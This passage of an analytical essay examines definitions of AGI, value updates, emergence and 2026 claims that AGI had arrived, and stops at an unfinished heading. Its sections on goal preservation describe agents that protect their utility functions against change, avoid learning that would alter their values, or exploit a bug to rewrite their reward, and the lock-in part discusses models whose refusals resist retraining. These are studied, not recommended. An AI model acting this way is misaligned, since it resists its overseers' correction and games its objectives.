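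In another case, the agent moves steadily towards lower values of a fixed function $F$:

$$\frac{d(C,U,V)}{dt} = -\nabla F(C,U,V)$$

$F$ is fixed, and it determines the direction of every change in the agent's values. If developers wrote $F$, they would in effect have decided in advance how those values could change. He and colleagues do not specify $F$ for the agent in the kitchen.

The paper reports no experiments. *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes a prototype called TongTong, a simulated little girl with her own value system. It puts her at the level of a three- or four-year-old on the Tong test, but this claim covers her level at only one time. To show that $V$ had expanded, researchers would have to measure her values before and after a period of experience and rule out new beliefs and plans as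 the cause of any change.

The definition is also difficult to apply. He and colleagues define AGI as "the learning process in the (C, U, V) space", but the monkey in their example goes through that process too. They call an agent a "Tong Agent" once its $C$, $U$ and $V$ have reached the human level, and this second condition excludes the monkey. If the process is also necessary, an agent that surpassed people at everything would stop being AGI once it reached equilibrium and had nothing left to learn.

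*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) treats the stopping problem as a limit of designing agents around values in a predefined space. It proposes using conflicts between evaluations, whereas He and colleagues recommend defining clear values and principles in advance. A conflict can prompt someone to rethink what matters, but it can also leave them unable to decide. Developers may also prefer an agent whose values stop changing, provided those values are good.

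### Why a capable agent might keep its values

An agent that understood how its values might change could have good reason to prevent the change. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions, the rules by which they score outcomes, unless designers explicitly counteract this. Omohundro allows for some exceptions. According to Bostrom, an agent has reason to protect its present final goals because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. This argument does not apply to subgoals, which an intelligent agent will change routinely as it learns. The same reasoning underlies Häggström's example of the AI that would keep its goal of making paperclips.

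*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses agents that can rewrite their own utility function at any step. It finds that whether the argument holds depends on how the agent evaluates its future.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Predicts the effect of rewriting itself? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | No | Rewrites its goal to something trivial |
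| Ignorant | Its present utility function | No | May damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Yes | Makes only harmless changes |

Their example is a chess program that receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move and finds a bug that lets it change its utility function to "always 1". Suppose it values each later move at 90 percent of the one before, and that honest play would earn it 0.5 per move on average. Playing on is then worth

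$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.9^2 + \cdots = \frac{0.5}{1 - 0.9} = 5$$

The hedonistic agent values using the bug at $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, so it uses the bug. The realistic agent foresees that its future self would be happy with any move and would play badly. If bad play earns 0.1 per move by the original standard, using the bug is worth only 1, so the realistic agent doesn't change its goal.

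Goal preservation therefore depends on an agent's design as well as its intelligence. Everitt and colleagues' proof also assumes that the agent has an explicit utility function, starts with an optimal policy and knows what each modification would do. Today's language models do not clearly meet any of these conditions, so the proof does not predict how they will behave.

Value updates create a problem for the (C, U, V) framework. Everitt and colleagues point out that if learning changes an agent's utility function, a realistic agent will want to modify itself to stop learning. For example, an agent at level $V_0$ that cared only about its own comfort would have a reason to avoid any experience that it foresaw would make it care about its neighbours. The agents that He and colleagues describe can develop freely only if they do not foresee such a change, cannot prevent it, or already want to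 become better.

Bostrom gives four reasons an agent might change its own final goals. It might want to become better, make its promises credible to others, satisfy (or frustrate) other agents' preferences about its goals, or save the storage space taken up by a part of its utility function that it will hardly ever need. In each case, the change serves the agent's existing goals.

This makes it hard to say when a final goal has really changed. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip-making AI could not recognise that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that an AI that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been closer to "make paperclips until you find something worthier", and its apparent change of values would have been a new belief about what was worthier. Häggström later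 admitted that this is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. A sceptic could explain away any value update with the same argument, so a test has to state beforehand which choices would count as evidence of one.

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, though doing so may still be useful. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to pursue any of its goals. This is convincing for goals that simply fade, as people's often do. It is weaker for deliberate changes, because the agent decides while it still has the old goal and can foresee that the change will make that goal harder to achieve. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that capable agents can change their values without being irrational, which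 is no reason to expect that they will.

### Müller and Cannon on reflecting about goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine a well-known argument that AI could destroy humanity. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first requires general intelligence, while the second requires only instrumental intelligence, which does not involve questioning the goal.

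Müller and Cannon compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who works out how to carry out orders, and general intelligence to the general, who has to keep redefining the problem as the battle changes. She may decide to lose a battle to win the war. An adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon call this stepping outside a "frame". A chess computer that became dangerous would also have to step outside its frame, since it would have to think about electricity supplies and its opponents' psychology. They think it should then be able to reflect on its goals as well.

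However, their examples do not show anyone acquiring a new value. The general still wants to win the war, so withdrawing is a new plan. The adult probably cared about the child's happiness before the game began and now gives it more weight than winning. This supports Häggström's reply that all the reasoning in such cases can serve goals the agent already has. He sees no clear example of intelligence that could not serve existing goals.

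Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. Häggström accepts that a superintelligent AI could do the same, but expects it would rarely revise its final goals. Müller and Cannon's argument supports requiring an AGI to be able to update its values, but not requiring it to do so habitually.

Bostrom had already tried to protect the orthogonality thesis from this objection by defining intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan superbly. An AI could also be extremely capable while lacking whatever faculty leads people to see that a goal is bad. It would not be fully general by Müller and Cannon's standard, but it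 might be just as dangerous.

Häggström adds that the existence of objective moral truths would not be enough to change an AI's goals. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to discover those truths, and knowing them would have to compel it to act on them. Philosophers dispute both of these conditions, as well as whether objective moral truths exist. Müller and Cannon reply to sceptics that anyone who thinks no goal is better than another should state this assumption openly and defend it.

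Häggström, following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, pictures an AI's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals and asks where such paths can end. If the orthogonality thesis is right, they can end almost anywhere. If all three moral claims are true, they end at a single point, the morally correct goal. There could also be a moderate number of possible endpoints, or the paths might never settle. Continual value updates would indicate high intelligence only if the paths never settled, and neither side argues for that. The other possibilities are consistent with the claim that values settle as AGI nears.

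### Preferences, drift and memory

To show that a model's values have changed, researchers must first show that it had values. A common check is whether its preferences are coherent. If it prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, it should also prefer tea to water. The results need to be compared with chance, because a model that answered at random would still pass for three out of four sets of three options on average. Comparing three options in pairs gives eight equally likely patterns of answers, and only two of them are circular.

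Coherent choices do not always express values. In Molinaro and colleagues' potion game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 very consistently preferred the first potion on the list, but this is no evidence that it cared about that potion. GPT-5's repeated use of one successful recipe is more likely to express a value, because it could mean that GPT-5 cared more about success than about learning. It could also reflect only a belief about what the game required.

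In Szeider's runs without a task, three of the six models kept to one kind of activity. Each run started afresh, so any consistency between runs must have come from the model and the setup they shared. The runs are a useful baseline, but they cannot show that experience changed anything, because no run could affect the next.

Over a single long run, behaviour can drift without any lasting change in values. On Cloos and colleagues' island, clearing the context every hour apparently stopped the agents from becoming idle, although the model's weights never changed. The goal drift that Akinrele and colleagues describe may have a similar cause. If a fresh copy given the same assignment starts out pursuing it, the accumulated text probably caused the drift.

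Notes last longer than a context, and on the island they clearly affected what agents did for many hours. But the best-documented effects came from beliefs, such as the false claim about jumping and the discovery of how to make extra cubes. The juggling agent that cancelled its own record may have learned only that its timing was wrong, or it may have started to care more about honest scoring than about high scores. Testing the agent on a different game in which cheating was easy would help to distinguish these explanations, especially if it played once with its notes and once without them.

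Learning that alters the model's weights could have more lasting effects, and they might be harder to notice. Suppose nightly retraining made an agent give accuracy one percent less weight each week. After a year the weight would be

$$0.99^{52} \approx 0.59$$

of what it had been, though no weekly comparison would have looked alarming. Developers should therefore compare each version with the original as well as with the one before. To find out what experience contributed, they could give two identical copies different work for a year under the same training rule, correct any differences in their factual beliefs, and then offer them the same hundred trade-offs. If the copies chose differently, their experience would have changed their values, though the developers' training rule would share the credit.

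### The Ontological Continuity Condition

A lasting change in values also requires something that lasts. Kahl makes this a requirement for AGI in the "Ontological Continuity Condition", which has three parts:

- Resetting the system must make a difference, so that a fresh copy could not simply take its place.
- The system's identity must be at risk.
- It must weigh its options over time as a single deliberator, with its history forming part of its present deliberation.

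Kahl argues that language models do not meet the condition because people can restart them, split them into several copies and correct them from outside. On this view, good performance across many fields would show growing competence but not AGI.

An agent with months of notes partly meets the condition. The agents on the island began as identical copies but ended with different notes, and replacing one agent's notes with another's would probably change what it did next. Still, anyone could copy the whole folder to create two agents with the same past.

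It is not obvious why that should matter to intelligence. If surgeons learned to copy a human brain, the patient would not become less intelligent when the copy woke up, but responsibility would be much harder to assign, since it would be unclear which of the two owed the patient's debts. Kahl is mainly concerned with responsibility. The condition is a threshold for AGI "understood as governance-relevant agency", and Kahl accepts that ordinary performance-based definitions do not settle whether a system is a unified subject. The condition could therefore help a court decide whether to hold an AI system answerable for a broken contract, but an employer who wanted to know whether the system could do the job would need a different test.

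## Behavioural phases short of AGI

A system that meets no proposed threshold for AGI can still behave in a way that deserves a name. The blogger behind the document task called the model's behaviour a "behavioral phase" and placed it just before AGI. Whether the name is useful depends on what "phase" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

### Three meanings of "phase"

A phase can be just a label for behaviours that tend to occur together. Parents who say a toddler is in a "no" phase mean that the child refuses food, baths and shoes in the same few months. The label is justified if the behaviours do occur together. In the document task, the model did not ask for confirmation, recovered from an error and kept to what the clerk needed. If models that rarely ask for confirmation were no better than others at recovering from errors, a single name for both behaviours would be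 misleading.

A phase can also be a stage in a fixed order, as a caterpillar comes before a butterfly. To show this, researchers have to follow many individuals over time and find that none reaches the later stage without passing through the earlier one. Most babies crawl before they walk, but some never crawl, so walking does not require crawling. For language models, researchers would similarly have to follow several model families through successive versions. Some orders need no such evidence because they hold by definition. In Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, for example, a system cannot reach the 90th percentile without reaching the 50th.

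In physics, a phase is a regime that a system enters through a sharp transition, as when water freezes. Researchers identify a transition by an abrupt change in the system while conditions change gradually, so they need many measurements on both sides of it. Physicists usually identify a new phase by an order parameter, such as the magnetisation of iron, which is zero above a certain temperature and nonzero below it. *Emergence* (2025) points out that researchers have struggled to agree on any measure that shows such clear breaks in language models.

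### The problem with "just before AGI"

The blogger, dosanko_tousan, uses "phase" to mean a stage, and likewise describes an earlier post as a report on the "sprouts" of AGI and the document task as its "blooming". A gardener can recognise a sprout because other plants of the same kind have grown from sprouts like it. Nobody has watched a language model develop into AGI by the blogger's own threshold, so nobody knows whether finishing a task unasked is an early form of AGI.

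Calling something a phase just before AGI requires knowing where AGI begins. The blogger asked GPT-5 how it would define the boundary between an agent and AGI, but the published summary of its reply contains no answer. Other definitions put the boundary in very different places. The model was probably already AGI by the standard that four academics defended in *Nature*, in which case its behaviour could not be a phase before AGI. AGI could still have been a long way off by METR's definition, which requires expert work on projects lasting months.

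The blogger's provisional threshold is at least a definite endpoint, because it requires goal generation or value updates. But nothing in the session suggests that models which finish tasks without confirmation later acquire either. They might improve at finishing tasks for decades without ever setting a goal of their own. Mice set goals but cannot make a handout, so the ability to finish such tasks does not have to come before the ability to set goals.

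"Just before" also implies that AGI is close. Language models using the ReAct loop were already completing short tasks without confirmation in 2022. If that behaviour marks the phase, the phase had lasted more than three years by the time the blogger noticed it. Observers can tell that a phase came just before AGI only once they know when AGI arrived, just as historians can call 1913 the last full year before the First World War only because they know when the war began.

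Researchers can study agent-like behaviour without deciding whether it counts as AGI. They could use the term "unprompted completion" for cases where a model finishes a multi-step task without asking for confirmation, although it could have asked. The term would remain usable whether or not AGI arrives, and even if AGI turns out to be a bad concept.

### A missing stage between narrow and general AI

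*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) offers a more developed proposal. Kriuk argues that a stage is missing between narrow AI and AGI, and defines it by how little people have to adjust a system. A system is more adaptive the fewer "human-specified tunable hyperparameters" it needs to perform competitively on a wide range of tasks. Hyperparameters are settings that people choose, such as how quickly a model learns during training, and Kriuk also counts the choice of a prompt.

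A fuller version of the definition has three conditions. The system must perform about as well as one that people have tuned for the task. Any settings that people choose must stay the same across tasks. The system must also reconfigure itself according to what it works out about the task, which excludes a huge model that learned every task during training and no longer adapts.

Kriuk combines performance and independence in an "adaptivity index":

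$$\alpha = \left(1 - \frac{h}{h_{\max}}\right)\rho$$

Here $h$ is the average number of settings that people must choose for each task, $h_{\max}$ is the number for a fully hand-tuned system, and $\rho$ is the system's performance as a share of the hand-tuned system's. If the hand-tuned system needs 50 settings, and a new system needs 5 and performs 95 percent as well, the index is $(1 - 5/50) \times 0.95 = 0.855$.

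Kriuk adds four criteria for deciding whether a system belongs in the category:

- It configures itself to suit the task.
- It notices when its circumstances have changed, without anyone telling it.
- It leaves people only the settings that it cannot yet choose for itself.
- It keeps its old skills when it adapts to something new.

By these standards most large language models are still narrow, however many subjects they cover, because people do much of the adapting by rewriting prompts and retraining the models. In the document task, the model made a small adaptation when it replaced a failed PDF program by itself. But the blogger credits the smooth performance to v5.3, a prompt a person wrote and refined. The more of the behaviour v5.3 explains, the less adaptive the model was by Kriuk's measure.

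The index is hard to calculate because a hundred-page prompt could count as one setting or as thousands. Kriuk acknowledges that developers could lower the count by fixing their choices during training. The monograph reports no new experiments, so it contains no measurement of a current language model.

Kriuk's claim that adaptive AI is a stage on the way to AGI is also doubtful. The monograph describes a program that tunes itself to solve one kind of equation and can do nothing else, and a large fixed model that is general but relies on people to prompt it. These examples suggest that adaptivity and generality are separate scales. A developer could make progress on either one first, so a system need not be adaptive but narrow before it becomes general.

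Kriuk sets out five maturity levels in order. At level 0, people choose all the settings. At levels 1 to 3, the system first takes over choosing the values of its settings, then its own structure, then adjustments during training. Level 4 would add the abilities that Kriuk reserves for AGI, including forming goals that no operator supplied and revising them in light of experience. These two abilities closely resemble the blogger's threshold. Kriuk says that methods for making systems adaptive do not directly address them, so reaching level 3 would not show that level 4 was near.

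### The lock-in phase

Amaral and Aschheim (2025), in *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis*, define a phase by how firmly a model keeps to its ways. They compare current language models to children before adolescence, who imitate others and are easy to redirect. On the way to AGI, they predict, models will go through a period in which their goals, refusals and preferences become stable and hard to change from outside. They look for four signs:

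- The model's behaviour stays the same when someone rewords a prompt, gives the model a different role or makes a mild attempt to get round its safeguards.
- The same internal features continue to produce the behaviour after a little more training.
- In models built from several "expert" sub-networks, similar inputs consistently go to the same experts.
- Reversing the model's main refusals and approvals takes extensive retraining or damages its other abilities.

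Amaral and Aschheim think that all four together are probably necessary for the reliability and agency of an AGI, but not sufficient.

Their main behavioural measure is "refusal elasticity". Researchers try to steer the model with a fixed set of prompts $S$ and record the probability $p_s$ that it refuses under each one. If $\bar{p}$ is the average of these probabilities, then

$$\mathrm{RE} = 1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{s \in S}\big[\,|p_s - \bar{p}|\,\big]$$

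Despite the name, a higher score means the model is less elastic. Suppose the model refuses 90 percent of the time under two prompts and 10 percent under two others. The average refusal rate is 0.5, each rate differs from it by 0.4, and the score is $1 - 2 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. A model that refused 90 percent of the time under all four prompts would score 1.

A model that never refused anything would get the same score, as would one that decided by tossing a coin. The score therefore measures consistency but doesn't show whether the model has an underlying preference. Two further measures help determine whether it does. One compares the model's full range of answers to differently worded versions of the same question. The other is the smallest change to the model's internal activity that reverses its stated positions.

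Amaral and Aschheim trained four small or medium-sized models on text in the style of a "Cautious Scientist" and saved copies during training. They tested each copy for refusals and for accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI games.

| Model | What happened to refusal elasticity | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| Gemma-2-2B | Rose from about 47% to 64% within 20 training steps, then drifted back towards its starting level by step 75 | −0.33 points |
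| Llama-3.2-1B | Refusals peaked, collapsed and partly recovered | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Rose from about 17% to over 80% | +4.01 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, at reduced numerical precision | Rose and stabilised | 0.00 |

Amaral and Aschheim conclude that lock-in is a rapid event, distinct from gradual drift. The scores changed quickly in some models, but lock-in should also last, and in Gemma most of the effect had worn off within 55 more steps. The 3B model had the largest rise, yet its internal alignment with the scientist persona hardly changed. The researchers suspect that part of the rise came from extra disclaimers. They had only five saved copies of the 8B model, too few to tell whether the change was sudden or gradual.

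The experiment also began with a persona that the researchers chose. It shows how quickly training can change a model's refusals, but the hypothesis is more interesting as a claim about models that settle without anyone trying to settle them. Amaral and Aschheim make five predictions, and each could turn out to be false:

- As models become more capable and more aware of their own situation, they become harder to steer.
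- Lock-in begins with an abrupt change that fits the data better than a smooth curve does.
- After that point, reversing a model's preferences does increasing damage to its other abilities.
- The settled traits survive further training, and also survive when developers train a new model to copy the old one.
- Large enough models settle during general training, without any persona to learn.

The paper doesn't report how its own four models compare with a smooth curve, so even the second prediction remains open. But other researchers could make that comparison, and the paper specifies what result would count against the prediction.

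### Settled values or changing ones

Amaral and Aschheim treat settled values as a sign that AGI is approaching, while the blogger accepts changing values as a sign that it has arrived. If a model's preferences stayed the same for a year, whatever its users said to it, Amaral and Aschheim would take this as evidence of lock-in. The blogger would conclude that the model had not reached AGI by one of the two possible routes.

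The two ideas are compatible if the cause of a change matters. A woman may ignore every stranger who tells her to work less, then change her priorities after her father falls ill. Her values resist outside pressure but respond to her own experience. Refusal elasticity tests only resistance to pressure. To study both, researchers would need to pressure a model to give up a preference and, separately, give it a long experience that bears on that preference.

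The model in the blogger's conversations showed little sign of lock-in, since it twice changed its account of itself to match the user's suggestions. Self-descriptions may be easier to change than refusals, though, and the blogger did not test refusals. If this behaviour came just before AGI, either lock-in is not a necessary step or it would have to happen very quickly.

### How steady improvement can look like a transition

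The idea that language models go through sharp transitions owes much to Wei, Tay and colleagues' *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They call an ability emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger models do, and they describe the change as a "phase transition". On a simple arithmetic test, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they had about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), when their scores jumped.

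The blogger writes that AGI "emerged", meaning that nobody designed it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some researchers also use the word for any ability that developers did not explicitly train. An ability can be emergent in this sense even if it improved gradually for years.

A year after Wei and colleagues' paper, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps came from the scoring. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability $p$, it gets all $L$ digits right with probability of about $p^L$. As $p$ rises steadily, $p^L$ stays close to zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same arithmetic answers by how many digits were wrong, the jump disappeared. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. On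 BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, neither of which gives credit for a nearly right answer.

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that must complete ten steps in a row:

| Success at each step | Average number of failed steps in ten | Success at the whole task | Longest task it finishes at least half the time |
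|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 2 | 11% | 3 steps |
| 90% | 1 | 35% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% | 68 steps |

Steady improvement can look like sudden autonomy to someone who sees only whether the finished file arrived. If an agent goes from fairly good to very good at the individual steps of a task, that person sees a system that nearly always needed help become one that hardly ever does.

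The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of completing the whole task falls to $s$ after about $\ln(s)/\ln(p)$ steps. Raising $p$ from 90 to 99 percent therefore lets a model complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. In February 2026, Willison quoted a programmer who had found Claude Opus 4.5 "an order of magnitude better" at coding than models released only months earlier. Higher reliability per step could explain that impression without the model having entered a new phase, although the impression doesn't rule one out.

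The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that one mistake ruins the task. Sinha and colleagues found that neither assumption holds. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they compared had the wrong total more than half the time. The models' own earlier mistakes, still visible in the text, made further mistakes more likely. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering.

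Recovering from errors has the opposite effect. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80 percent of steps but notices each failure and retries once, with the same chance of success. Each step then succeeds $1 - 0.2^2 = 96$ percent of the time, and the ten-step task succeeds about 66 percent of the time instead of 11. The error message in the document task gave the model such a second chance. A harness that reports errors clearly could therefore make an agent seem much more autonomous without any change to the model.

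Some transitions may still be real. Wei and colleagues had already noted that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual gains, but they pointed out that jumps also occur on classification tasks, which do not require long answers. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used continuous measures, including the probability a model assigned to the correct answer. Performance still improved only after the model's error at predicting text fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks, including French-to-English translation, that still show jumps under other measures.

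In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for much of the evidence on both sides. They trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting conditions, and tested whether the models could add longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the models split into those that could and those that could not. The split remained under a continuous measure, so the scoring had not created it. But the share that succeeded mostly rose gradually as the models got larger.

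A jump can therefore be real for an individual model even when the trend across models is smooth. Researchers who train one model at each size may see a sudden transition at a point that depends partly on luck. These experiments used small models, and nobody could afford to train hundreds of copies of a leading one. Because luck plays a part, a striking difference between one released model and the next is weak evidence that every model of that size or generation would show it.

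### Four tests for a named phase

In *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2025) argue that researchers should study AI agents much as behavioural scientists study people and animals. Besides recording whether an agent succeeds, researchers would observe what it does, change its situation and interpret how it responds.

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) uses an example from biology to show why the situation matters. Some fish produce weak electric fields to find objects in the dark, and adjust them when another fish comes near. Researchers had mapped this response with signals that covered the whole fish. They learned only by watching the fish hunt that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce much narrower ones. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism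 that the earlier tests had missed.

For language models, Friedman and Duede suggest varying the training and system instructions, the prompts, the available tools and how much of the earlier conversation the model can see. A phase that appeared with only one combination of these would probably be due to the setup.

This approach suggests four tests for a named phase: markers that don't refer to AGI, independent replication, a measurable onset, and predictions that could fail.

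The document-task record partly meets the requirement for markers that an outsider can check. Someone with the full log could check whether the model asked for confirmation and whether it tried another program after an error, but would need a scoring rule to judge whether it was "focused solely on helping the clerk". The blogger's name for the phase does not meet the requirement, because it identifies the behaviour by its position before AGI. Amaral and Aschheim's measures of lock-in meet it better, since anyone can calculate them without having an opinion about AGI.

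Others cannot replicate the recorded document task with v5.3 while its prompt stays private. Amaral and Aschheim have published their code and the results for each saved copy, so others can at least repeat their experiment. Even repeating the document task would not be enough to establish a phase, because unprompted completion would also have to appear in other models, with other prompts and tools, and in work other than making documents.

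The blogger did not give the same job to earlier models, so the record does not measure onset either. Researchers could give successive versions a fixed set of tasks and record how often each one finishes unasked. They should also score the individual steps, because small gains on each step can compound into what looks like a transition on long tasks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether an apparent jump persists under different measures, test cases and prompts, and whether some internal mechanism explains it. Several continuous measures that change abruptly at the same point would be better evidence than one, and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports a pattern of this kind during training.

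Prediction is the hardest test, and *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) shows that it is possible for small models. Howe predicted when particular abilities would appear in individual training runs, giving each forecast as an interval that should be right 90 percent of the time. The intervals were right in all 15 held-out runs. Without changing the method further, Howe then applied it to two new kinds of model, and the intervals were right in 10 of 10 runs for one and 9 of 10 for the other.

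The blogger makes no prediction of this kind, though one could derive some from the idea of unprompted completion. If unprompted completion is a real cluster of behaviours, models that usually finish documents unasked should also finish spreadsheets and travel bookings unasked, and should recover from errors more often than other models. They should still stop to ask when a necessary fact is missing. To justify "just before AGI", the blogger would also have to predict that models showing this behaviour will soon generate goals or update their values, and say how soon.

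## Who declares AGI, and how the definitions have shifted

In September 2026, two of the most powerful people in the AI industry said that AGI had arrived, or probably had. Unlike the blogger who called a finished handout AGI, they did not define the term.

### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might look back on this model as the arrival of AGI, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account quoted by Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI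 Eras Tour*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that the model that crosses most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next one.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was less hesitant, writing on X on 6 September that AGI had arrived. Nvidia makes the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra. Huang had said much the same in March on Lex Fridman's podcast, where, according to Fortune (2026), Fridman offered him an unusual test: whether AI could start a technology company and build it up to a value of $1 billion. Huang's September post did not mention that test. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that on the same day OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

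Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's claim as one about history. The first smartphone lacked many features of today's phones but still began the smartphone era, which people could only see later. This reading is fair, but it means nobody can test the claim yet. Huang's claim was about the present, so it needs evidence that exists now.

### The AGI Society's review

On 10 September the AGI Society, which supports a conference and a journal on the subject, published a review of that evidence. The review found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The society therefore compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed, and found that none is generally accepted. The tests include Alan Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a system can produce something that its designers cannot explain by its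 design. For both, the society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models.

The review also warns against crediting one system with the achievements of another. Within days of the two declarations, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but it does not show that Astra could have found it.

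This matters less for Brockman's claim, since an era can include several systems, but it also matters for the critics. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) quotes Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, as saying "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". Halperin had recently asked an AI to move his old playlists to Spotify, which it did only after he supervised it for three hours. The AI was GPT-5.6, so his experience is weak evidence about Astra.

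### Marcus's reply and the ten tasks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, answered Huang within hours. He objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang did, which is a good reason to check his claim but doesn't suggest that it is false.

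Marcus referred to a list of ten tasks that he had drawn up for a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that Brundage would win if AI systems could do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, in the opinion of a panel of judges. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity; if Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000. On those terms, Brundage breaks even only if his chance of winning is

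$$\frac{20{,}000}{20{,}000 + 2{,}000} \approx 91\%$$

Marcus and Brundage also regard completing eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Most adults can do some of the tasks, such as laughing at the right moments in a film or mastering a new video game within hours. But one reader objected that three of them require work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, which is closer to superintelligence. The threshold of eight supports this objection, because a system that did the other seven tasks would still need at least one success at prize-winning level. Nearly everyone alive would fail the same test. According to the post, some of the criteria came from an essay about matching leading humans.

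Forrester, a consultancy, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had also helped develop the definition of AGI based on a well-educated adult. The accusation is partly unfair, since Marcus and Brundage made their bet soon after Brundage left OpenAI and the tasks were not a response to Astra. But a system could match a well-educated adult in every respect and still not meet the bet's terms, so Marcus can't use both standards as the threshold for AGI. The bet's advantage is that he put it in writing, with a deadline and judges, before anyone knew the result.

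Forrester also published its criteria in advance, in August 2025, and concludes that AGI has arrived but is "just barely competent". It defines AGI as software that can pursue goals autonomously across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. But the first of its four stages, which it says Astra has reached, requires only effective work "within a specific domain under close supervision". A system at that stage would not meet Forrester's own definition, which requires autonomy and more than one domain.

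### Other objections

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, promised to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). Such failures would refute the claim that Astra matches every human cognitive ability, but not the claim that it matches most of them, which is all that several definitions require.

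Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that Astra has not achieved AGI because there is no stable definition to judge it by. She sees "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". Her argument is a good reason to reject Huang's confidence, but it also makes a confident "no" hard to defend, because if the term has no stable meaning, the question has no answer until someone picks a definition.

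Later in the month, Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* reported the views of two pioneers of the field. Ben Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. That is a high standard, since a system that could do everything Goertzel can do would be very general. Joscha Bach objected to the resources used, arguing that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would learn better from far less reading. This is close to Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficiency in learning, and by that standard a model that has read much of the internet starts with an enormous advantage.

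### What depends on the label: the Microsoft contract

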